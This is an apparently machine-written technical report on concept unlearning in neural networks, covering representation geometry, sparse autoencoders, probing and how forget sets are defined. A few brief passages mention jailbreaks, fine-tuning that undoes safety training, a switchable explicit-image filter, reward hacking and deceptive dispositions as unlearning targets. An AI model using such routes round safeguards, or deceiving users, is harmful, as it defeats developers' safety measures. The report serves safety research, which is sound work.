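# Unlearning Concepts in Neural Networks: Removing an Attribute, a Style or a Body of Knowledge

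## From deleting training examples to removing concepts

Concept unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it recognises, uses or produces a high-level concept less. A concept is, roughly, a property or topic that a person can name and that many inputs share, such as smiling, watercolour style or the Harry Potter books. Concept unlearning grew out of machine unlearning, a field named in 2015 that at first had the narrower aim of deleting the influence of particular training examples, often because someone had asked for their data to be deleted. Researchers now also try to remove concepts from image classifiers, image generators and language models.

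A painter might ask the maker of an image generator to stop it producing pictures in her style. Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator, will imitate many living artists for anyone who types "art in the style of" and a name, and several artists have sued its makers. Style is also a standard test case in research on erasing concepts. *ActErase* (2026) tests its erasure method on the styles of Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso.

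The obvious remedy is to delete the painter's works from the training data and train the generator again. But Liu (2024) points out in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that an artist can supply samples of a style but has no way to collect every copy on the internet, let alone other people's adaptations. Searching the captions for the painter's name is of limited help, because the results can depend heavily on which form of the name is used. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) counted 19 training images under "Gustav Adolf Mossa" and 15,850 under plain "Mossa". They also estimated that a Stable Diffusion model needs between 112 and 241 images to imitate an art style, depending on the model and the set of artists. They compared artists with many and few images, because training a new model for each count would have been too expensive. If the estimate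 is even roughly right, deletion has to be nearly perfect. Van Gogh accounts for about 213,000 training images, so a search that caught 99.8 percent of them would leave more than 400.

Deleting every listed work can still leave the concept in the model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed studio pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own licensed photographs from places like Disney World, and the model still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

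### What is inside a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units, and each unit takes a weighted combination of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Training adjusts these weights. The training program feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The vector of numbers that a layer computes for one input is called its activation, or internal representation. Activations change with every input, even after training ends and the weights are fixed.

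A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations, such as whether the face in a photograph is smiling. Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a smaller dataset, and many unlearning methods are a form of it.

The rest of this report is mainly about language models and text-to-image diffusion models. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and, guided by a written prompt, removes a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains.

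Training on each of the painter's pictures slightly changed a great many of such a network's weights, and every later update started from the changed values. The network therefore has no entry for her that an engineer could delete like a row in a database.

### Unlearning as deletion

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang set out the problem in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. One motive was privacy. Another was security, because an attacker can slip false samples into a malware detector's training data. They also wanted to make systems more usable. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the owner kept getting news about the show on his phone after deleting the search.

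Their method suits learning algorithms that depend on the data only through a few sums. The model can be written as Learn(G₁, …, Gₘ), where each G is the sum of some easily computed quantity g(x) over all training examples x. Forgetting one example means subtracting its g(x) from each sum and running Learn again. Suppose a detector has seen 1,000 malicious programs, 300 of which contain a certain feature, so it estimates the probability of the feature as 300/1,000. Forgetting one program that has the feature changes this to 299/999, which is exactly what retraining without that program would give. For a JavaScript malware detector called Zozzle, this method cut the time needed for forgetting from over a day to under a second.

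Cao and Yang judged unlearning by two measures, timeliness and completeness. Timeliness is how much faster unlearning is than retraining from scratch. Completeness is the share of test inputs on which the unlearned and retrained systems give the same prediction. This second measure made the retrained system the field's standard of comparison.

Deep networks do not reduce to a few fixed sums, and because training processes the data in random order, two runs on the same data end with different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines unlearning by comparing distributions of models. A method succeeds if models that were trained on an example and then unlearned it have the same distribution as models that were never trained on it.

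Their own method meets the definition by limiting how far any example's influence can spread. It splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. When someone withdraws an example, only the model for its shard needs retraining, and starting from a saved intermediate copy of that model shortens the work. With 20 shards, on a simple data set of purchases, this handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the speed-up was only 1.36 times and accuracy fell by about 19 points, though starting from an already trained network reduced that drop to about two points.

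Three terms from this work recur throughout the literature. The forget set is data representing what the model should unlearn, and the retain set is data representing what must stay unchanged. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. These terms are clear enough when the request is a list of files. When the request names a concept, the forget set is only a sample of what the model should unlearn, and the retrained reference is hard to define because nobody can say exactly which data to leave out.

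### From examples to features, concepts and knowledge

Privacy requests also came to involve more than single examples. A celebrity's leaked home address, for instance, may appear in thousands of posts. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) calculated that with 20 shards, changing as few as 150 data points is enough to affect every shard, at which point sharding has no advantage over retraining the whole model. Deleting whole posts also removes everything else in them.

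Warnecke and colleagues proposed correcting the offending entries instead. Let z be an original data point and z̃ the same point with the address blanked out, or with race or gender neutralised in a credit-scoring record. The corrected model minimises the old training loss plus the loss on z̃ minus the loss on z. The method uses derivatives of the loss to estimate how the weights would change, then applies that change in one update, which avoids solving the new problem from scratch. They proved a guarantee for simple models such as logistic regression, but their evidence for deep networks is experimental. Requests could now target particular features instead of whole examples, but somebody still had to know where the unwanted entries were.

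Work on image generators dropped that condition. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) aims to erase a visual concept that the model may have learned "from a large and unknown subset of the training data". The method starts from the concept's name and needs no list of images. Filtering the training data had only partly worked for Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers removed explicit images and trained again, using 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, the retrained model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the older version 1.4.

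With language models, unlearning requests broadened further to include pieces of knowledge. Liu gives the example of the statement that Joe Biden is president of the United States, which occurs in news reports, books and private messages in many wordings, and asks whether unlearning Biden would also mean unlearning the colour of his cat. A request to forget a piece of knowledge does not specify which related facts the model should also forget.

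Researchers now pursue four kinds of target. An attribute is a concept that an input has or lacks alongside its other properties, like gender in a job application, and researchers usually remove it to reduce bias. The reason for removing a style or an object, such as a painter's manner or a cartoon character, is often copyright. A body of knowledge may be harmless, like a series of novels, which makes it convenient for experiments, or dangerous, like methods for making biological weapons, where the reason for removal is safety. The last kind is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving users. Removing a disposition needs particular care, since a model that no longer deceives should still recognise deception in others.

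Safety concerns changed what people wanted from unlearning. Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2023 that a model for high-stakes use should have only the knowledge its task requires. Users kept finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that brought out abilities developers had tried to train away, and fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could undo safety training. Casper blamed these failures on developers' reliance on fine-tuning, which he said corrects a model's outward behaviour but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. He wanted developers to narrow the model itself by removing either everything outside its task or specific abilities.

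Unlearning research at the time focused on privacy and did not aim at this. Someone replying to Casper cited a competition that same year in which entrants had to make an age predictor forget certain face photographs. They added that if the danger lies in identifiable documents, a developer can leave them out before training. The harder case is a model that learns from ordinary biology and computer science textbooks and can assemble something dangerous from individually harmless pages.

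Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a paper with Casper among its authors, list the motives more fully:

- managing hazardous knowledge, for example of chemical weapons or cyberattacks
- closing off jailbreaks
- correcting behaviour at odds with human values, including a model's habit of exploiting flaws in its training reward
- meeting privacy law

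They consider the last of these, the problem unlearning was first developed to solve, the most viable, because it concerns specific, identifiable data points. They are much less hopeful about removing hazardous knowledge, since a model may reconstruct it from the harmless knowledge it kept.

### What a method has to achieve

A method for removing a concept must meet three requirements. It must remove the concept under every wording, not only the one used in training, so an image generator that has unlearned Van Gogh should also fail to imitate him when the prompt asks for "the painter of *The Starry Night*". It must preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities, including closely related ones such as the styles of other Post-Impressionists. And the removal must last when users try clever prompts or train the model further. Barez and colleagues add that the method should not need too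 much time or computing power.

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on about nine million photographs, after filtering out nearly all paintings and drawings. They then fine-tuned a small add-on using between 9 and 50 paintings by one artist. When they asked people which pictures better matched the artist's style, 76 percent preferred the add-on's pictures to those Stable Diffusion made when prompted with the artist's name. Someone with a few dozen paintings can therefore teach a style to a model that never learned it, and no unlearning method can prevent that. A sensible requirement, weaker than permanence, is that a model should relearn a removed concept no faster than a model that had never learned it would.

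How well a result lasts depends a good deal on whether the concept was suppressed or removed. Suppression stops the model from showing the concept but leaves it encoded, while removal takes the information out of the model. Telling a chatbot to pretend it has never heard of Harry Potter is pure suppression, and Liu observes that this works best for things the model knows well. Filters on a system's output also leave the model unchanged. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, which anybody with the published code could switch off. Fine-tuned models are harder to classify, because suppression and removal can produce the same outputs on ordinary prompts. Telling them apart requires a probe, an attack or some retraining.

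Bogen and colleagues use the same two words somewhat differently. They use "removal" to mean taking data out of the training set and retraining the model, or approximating that process. They hold that removal cannot target a general concept such as Spiderman, which a model learns by combining many sources. They use "suppression" to mean any attempt to make unwanted outputs less likely, whether by changing the model or by filtering its outputs. They conclude that most methods called unlearning in generative AI are suppression.

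## What counts as a concept inside a network

Before removing a concept, an engineer has to decide what the concept consists of inside the network. Researchers have defined it as a group of examples, a direction in activation space, a feature found by a second network, a region of activation space, or a structure in the weights. Each definition leads to a different edit. In practice the definitions overlap, since most ways of finding a direction or a region start from a group of examples.

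### A group of examples

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, start from the familiar idea of a concept as a group of examples with a recognisable property in common, and add that a researcher must be able to locate it in the model's internal representations. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concept Inference and Data Poisoning*, use the word differently. They call "deer" a class, meaning one of the labels an image classifier can give, and use "concept" for something that helps to explain the label, such as "antler".

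Defining a concept by examples takes little expertise. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) used about 30 pictures from a search engine in some experiments, and the network doesn't need to have had a label for the concept. But any group of examples shares more than one property. Zebra photographs meant to represent stripes also have legs, manes and grass in common. The examples also don't show where in the network the concept lies. An engineer can only use them to change the model until it responds differently to such inputs, which is roughly what fine-tuning on a forget set does.

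### A direction in activation space

Kim and colleagues used examples of a concept to find a direction that represents it. They fed a trained image classifier pictures of stripes and random pictures, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the linear classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped side.

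Kim and colleagues also used the vector to measure how much a class depends on the concept. For each zebra picture, they calculated whether a small step along the vector would raise the network's score for "zebra", and then took the share of pictures for which it did. Because a random collection of pictures also yields a vector, they repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept only concepts whose share differed consistently from one half. This test screens out meaningless vectors, but a vector that passes can still mix the concept with others. For example, when they ranked pictures of stripes by a vector learned from images of chief executives, pinstripes came top.

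Such vectors rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Early evidence came from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. They argue that directions suit the way networks compute, because units take weighted sums and a unit in the next layer can therefore pick out a direction in one step.

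Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as any factor that can vary on its own, such as the language of a text or the gender of the person it describes. They noticed that "linear" had been used for several different claims:

- pairs of words that differ only in the concept all differ by the same vector
- a linear probe can predict the concept
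- adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone

They proved that these fit together at the last layer of a language model, provided one measures angles suitably. They also warned that a probe can pick up correlated concepts. For example, if the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French would partly detect whether a text is about men.

If a concept is a direction v of length 1, removing it is a projection. The edit subtracts from each activation h its component along v, which gives h − (v·h)v.

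Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list studies that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places. They also list enough exceptions to refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute, so it gives little assurance that any other concept will be one. Results depend on the model, the layer, the data and the exact definition of the concept. One study found directions for relations that appear often in training text, such as between a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as between a company and its chief executive.

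Whether a concept can be found in a network can depend on how the concept is defined. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When researchers instead probed for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 percent at the fourth layer. An engineer who tested only for piece color would have wrongly concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

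Theory is of limited help here because the proofs cover only the last layer, while Lee and colleagues note that adding a sentiment vector works best in the middle layers. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that many concepts also lack the natural opposite that the word-pair definition needs. For example, "male" has the opposite "female", but "is an animal" has no natural opposite. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

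### Superposition and the cost of removing a direction

A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If the directions need only be nearly perpendicular, the number that can fit grows exponentially with n. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, with some overlap between their directions.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since one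 active feature looks like weak activity in others, but rare features are seldom active together and the network's non-linear functions can filter out small errors. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far these results apply to large models.

Projecting out one direction to unlearn a concept also removes part of every direction that is not perpendicular to it. Let u and v be the unit-length directions of concepts A and B, say donkey and horse, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. Projecting out v turns u into u − 0.8v, whose squared length is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. A later layer that measures A along u then gets 36 percent of its former signal. At a cosine of −1, the two concepts lie on the same line, and nothing of A is left. If five feature directions form a regular pentagon, projecting out one leaves its two neighbours with about 90 percent of their squared length and the two on the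 far side with about 35 percent.

Another linear map, the oblique projection P, deletes B and keeps A by sending v to zero and leaving u unchanged. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves that any such map amplifies some vector by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between u and v. At a cosine of 0.8, the vector w = u − 0.8v has length 0.6, and P sends it to u, which has length 1, so w grows by a factor of about 1.67. Anything else the network stores along w grows by the same factor and ends up on the direction for A. At a cosine of 0.99 the factor is about seven. At −1 no linear map can delete B and keep A. A non-linear output can still suppress B, but B may remain recoverable.

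Features can form opposite pairs without anyone imposing them. Samanta and colleagues trained a small autoencoder 1,200 times, varying how often two particular features occurred together. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions in 5 percent of runs when they could occur together freely, and in 48 percent when they were most restricted from occurring together.

The cosine depends on how one measures angles. A language model computes each word's probability from the products of a context vector with the word vectors. Stretching the word vectors and shrinking the context vectors to match can change the angles between concepts while leaving every output the same. Park and colleagues therefore propose a measure that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, and they estimate it from the spread of the word vectors. Their experiments on the language model LLaMA-2 gave the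 expected pattern. But Lee and colleagues report that later work found random vectors nearly perpendicular as well, so a right angle is weak evidence that two concepts are separate.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

If features overlap, single units will respond to unrelated mixtures of them, and examining units one by one will not reveal the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to take the mixture apart. In the standard form that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, set out, it receives an activation a and computes

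f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The function σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f is much longer than a. For Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 numbers per activation, Chanin and colleagues used autoencoders with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 entries in f. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the entries of f, which pushes most entries to zero for any given input. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training requires no labels, and a researcher names each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. The best-known example is a feature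 for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it turned the model's answers towards the bridge.

On this account an engineer removes a concept by finding its features and setting them to zero. But the features do not always match the concepts people have in mind. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several features. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens (the words and word pieces a language model handles) that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Conversely, *Tree SAE* (2026) describes autoencoders that learn a single feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle". Splitting does little harm if the engineer finds all the parts, but an engineer trying to remove "red" by deleting the "red triangle" feature would leave red squares untouched.

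Feature absorption is harder to notice. One Gemma feature seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most such tokens, but not on "short", though the model could still spell the word. A different feature, active on "short" and "SHORT", contained a component of the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the feature was about five times as active, so its contribution was similar. Switching off this feature made the model worse at naming the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off had no significant effect.

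The sparsity penalty causes this absorption. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so an autoencoder that folds the general concept into the specific one can reconstruct the activation equally well with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the size or the penalty did not eliminate it. An engineer who deleted the "starts with S" feature would therefore leave the concept in place for an unpredictable set of words.

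A concept may also be a combination of features, some of which belong to other concepts too. *MeGU* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" more loosely, for any pattern a network extracts from its input, and gives dinosaur and wolf as an example. The two concepts share some patterns, and each has others of its own. To unlearn dinosaurs, an engineer should suppress only the patterns unique to them.

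### Circles and regions

Some concepts do not fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they vary more or less independently, and dog breeds are reducible because a dog is coded as one breed or another. The days of the week are irreducible, and their activations in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B lie in order around a circle. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use such circles to work out which day falls a given number of days after another.

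Projecting out one direction would flatten the circle onto a line and leave most of the days distinguishable, so the engineer has to remove the whole plane. Autoencoders tend to obscure this two-dimensional structure, because the sparsity penalty discourages using two features together to mark a position on the circle. The dictionary is likely to contain many features that point to different places around it, and Engels and colleagues found their circles by clustering features with similar directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, with many local features each covering part of one concept.

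*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) defines a concept as a space of possible values, such as a line for time, or a plane or sphere for location. The network maps this space into its activations as a curve or sheet, which may bend. Bending limits linear methods. For example, in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), linear probes trained at one place on a curved representation worked only near that place.

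A neat geometric shape in the activations can also be misleading. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the weekday circle is continuous, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday would mean something like late Monday. They moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output barely changed near each day but changed abruptly between days. Naming an hour in the prompt shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and adding "very rainy" shifted it about as much. In ordinary web text, the activations clustered at the seven days. The circle is better described as seven separate states arranged in a ring.

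A looser definition covers all these shapes. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) define a concept as a region of activation space where examples of the concept are much more common than other inputs. For example, an image classifier might place tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square, and lions and cows at the other two. A straight line can cut off any one animal, so the network classifies all four correctly, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Stripes therefore have no direction in this space, but they occupy a region made up of two separate clusters. To find such regions, the paper's method trains a classifier that has a curved boundary and measures how close an activation lies to known examples with and without the concept.

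*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image generators. It defines the region of "horse" as the set of activations, at one layer and one denoising step, from all prompts that lead to a picture containing a horse. This includes activations from a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack, even if the prompt doesn't use the word "horse". The engineer must then change the model so that none of these prompts produces a horse. This is more demanding than deleting a direction, and the definition doesn't provide a formula for doing it.

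Regions of related concepts overlap, and Wang and colleagues prove that this overlap limits how well any robust method can preserve neighbouring concepts. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they estimated that 81 percent of the horse region is shared with neighbours such as donkey, foal and mare, while 27 percent of the castle region is shared with neighbours such as palace. But "mare" alone accounts for 78 percent, so much of the measured overlap is between a concept and its own subtypes, which an engineer asked to remove horses would presumably want to remove too.

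### A structure in the weights

Activations vanish after each input, so a permanent edit must change the weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues look for concepts in one part of a language model's layers, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which earlier research had found to act as a kind of memory. Its output for an input x is a weighted sum,

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … .

The vectors v are rows of a weight matrix and stay the same for every input. The numbers a depend on the input and determine how much of each vector is added. If one vector encoded only knowledge of Harry Potter, an engineer could remove that knowledge by deleting the vector.

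Some vectors correspond to a recognisable concept, but often one concept is spread over many vectors, or a single vector mixes several concepts, as one would expect from superposition. Deleting whole vectors would then remove too little or too much. PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, instead breaks the vectors down into sparse-autoencoder features and deletes only the relevant ones. Weight-based and feature-based definitions of a concept are therefore less independent than they look, and faults in the autoencoder can carry over into the weight edit.

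### What a probe can read and what the network uses

A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about a concept, but not that later layers use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a causal test for this, which erases the concept from the activations, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether its predictions get worse.

They tried it on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. The concepts were grammatical, such as a word's part of speech. To erase one, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, projected out the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. (LEACE, a later method, erases linear information in a single step.) They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction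 layer. Before erasure, that layer predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

| Concept erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
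| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could predict fairly well whether a word began a phrase, yet erasing that information did not hurt performance. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 percentage points. Removing many directions will damage a network whatever they encode, so the last column shows the effect of removing the same number at random. For part of speech, random removal did far less damage. The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing, because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 at random did almost as much damage.

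A second check tests whether the procedure erased more than intended. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. Across the six concepts they studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much the network depended on a concept.

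The outcome also depends on the task and the layer. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.3. They suggest that the network may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last. An engineer who erases a concept in the layer where a probe finds it most easily may therefore erase it after the network has used it.

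A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a concept is absent either. If the four animals are at the corners of a square, with the striped ones at opposite corners, no linear probe can separate the striped animals from the others, but a network with one more non-linear layer could.

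## Specifying what to forget, what to keep and what to compare with

Most unlearning methods take data as input. Before running one, an engineer has to turn a request such as "forget this painter's style" into a forget set and a retain set, and decide what would count as success. Even a method that works correctly can leave the concept in place if the forget set is poor.

### A forget set is only a sample

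Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and S_full every example of the concept in D. Untraining aims to produce the model that would have resulted from training on D without S. Unlearning, in their sense, aims to produce the model that would have resulted from training on D without S_full, even though the engineer supplies only S. In practice the two goals coincide only when S contains every example of the concept.

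Suppose a painter has 300 pictures in the training data, all captioned with her name, and the data also contains 2,000 imitations by admirers, captioned only "misty harbour, watercolour". An engineer deletes the 300 pictures and trains the model again. This untrains her pictures perfectly but does not unlearn the style. The new model no longer connects her name with the style, but it learns the style from the imitations and will produce it for anyone who asks for a misty harbour in watercolour. This can happen even if the original model had learned the style mainly from her own pictures.

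Triantafillou and colleagues explain the gap with a memorisation score. An example's score is the probability that a model trained with it predicts it correctly, minus the probability for a model trained without it. A cat photograph mislabelled "chair" scores high because nothing else in the data would teach that label, while an ordinary cat photograph scores close to zero. If the forget set contains a few ordinary cat photographs and many others remain in the training data, untraining requires almost no change to the model, but unlearning cats requires a large one. They cite experiments with corrupted training data in which methods that worked when given every corrupted example failed badly when given only some.

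The two goals also need different tests. A membership inference attack estimates whether a particular example was in the training data, so it suits untraining. A model could pass that test on every document in a forget set about weapons and still retain the same knowledge from other documents.

A forget set can also cover too much, because each example carries several concepts. The painter's pictures contain boats, gulls and water as well as her style, and those pictures alone don't show which property to remove. Harbour scenes by other painters in the retain set help to separate them. Even with unlimited data, somebody has to decide where the concept's boundary lies. Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that deleting all copyrighted pictures of Spiderman would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything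 to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might work, but it would remove far more than intended. Some abilities have no sensible boundary. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which an image model may learn from many kinds of picture.

### When the label does not match the concept

Engineers often use a dataset's labels to choose the forget set. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when the labels are narrower or wider than the concept. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs sorted into 100 classes and 20 broader groups. In their running example, the forget set is always the images labelled "boy" and "girl", but the request may be to forget boys and girls or to forget people in general. The classifier may also use either the 100 narrow labels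 or the 20 broad ones.

The table gives the accuracy on images of the requested concept after unlearning. Fine-tuning here means further training on all the data outside the forget set. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the error on the forget set.

| Classifier's labels | Concept to forget | Retrained reference | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 narrow | boys and girls | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
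| 100 narrow | people | 0.0% | 58.2% | 21.4% |
| 20 broad | boys and girls | 88.2% | 92.7% | 6.8% |
| 20 broad | people | 0.0% | 82.6% | 6.0% |

Both methods work well in the first row, the case that most earlier research studied. In the second row, fine-tuning leaves 58 percent, about what one would expect if the model forgot boys and girls but kept men, women and babies. In the third row, the classifier's only label for a boy is "people". A model trained without any examples of boys still labels them correctly 88 percent of the time, because it learned from the other people in the data. Gradient ascent therefore removes far too much.

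Zhu and colleagues explain these results by distances in activation space, since unlearning one example also affects nearby ones. A classifier with broad labels places people close together, so gradient ascent on boys and girls also damages performance on adults. With narrow labels, the classes lie further apart, and the effect doesn't spread far enough to cover all people.

Their own method, TARF, uses this spread to complete the forget set. It runs gradient ascent briefly, finds the other classes whose error changes most like the forget set's, and leaves them out of the retain set. The engineer must already know how many classes belong to the concept. The method could also select a neighbouring concept by mistake if the network stores it close to the target.

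### Defining a concept by its facts

For language models, *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a set of facts, which avoids the need for training examples. Each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). Together, many triplets form a knowledge graph, with people, places and events as nodes and relations as edges. The concept U is the set of all triplets in which the target appears as subject or object.

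Let g(text) be the set of triplets that a text expresses, which another language model can extract. A model has unlearned U if, for every prompt x and every triplet k in U,

k ∉ g(x) implies k ∉ g(x followed by the model's answer).

The model's answer must not add a fact about the target that the prompt did not contain. If someone asks who defeated Voldemort and the model answers "Harry Potter", it breaks this rule. If the prompt includes a passage about Harry Potter, the model may summarise it. Nobody can check every prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues test two simpler requirements. The model must not name the target when given facts about it (node unlearning), and must not supply the facts when given the name (edge unlearning).

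The model also generates its own forget set. The method prompts it to list triplets about the target, keeps those that the original model classifies as valid, and trains against them. It repeats the prompt in each round to catch facts that remain. It also trains against ordinary sentences that the original model wrote about the target. This avoids the need to know the training data, but it can miss facts that the model doesn't mention when prompted this way.

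The definition is also narrow. "Hermione studied at Hogwarts" does not mention Harry Potter, so forgetting the books would require many more targets. Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, for future work.

A knowledge graph also helps in choosing what to keep. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for language models, tests whether a method can delete one triplet while preserving unrelated facts within a few steps of its subject. If the deleted fact is the painter's birthplace, the retained facts might include her teacher's name, one step away, and the teacher's nationality, two steps away. These facts test precision more strictly than general knowledge far from the subject in the graph. The benchmark also measures multi-hop leakage, where a model infers the deleted fact from a chain of others. For example, it might infer the painter's birthplace from the facts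 that she was born in the same town as her brother and that he was born in Lyon.

### Three standards of success

The most common standard is the retrained reference. One formal version requires, for any set R of possible weights,

P(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model in R) + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical, as in Bourtoule and colleagues' definition. For a concept, the retrained model should be one that never saw any of S_full.

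Another standard is a model that acts as someone ignorant of the concept would. ELM, a method for language models, aims to imitate such a "novice". This standard doesn't require the training data, but somebody has to decide how an ignorant person would answer. If asked which school Harry Potter attends, that person might say they don't know or name a plausible English boarding school.

The easiest standard to measure is a chance-level score, such as 25 percent on questions with four options.

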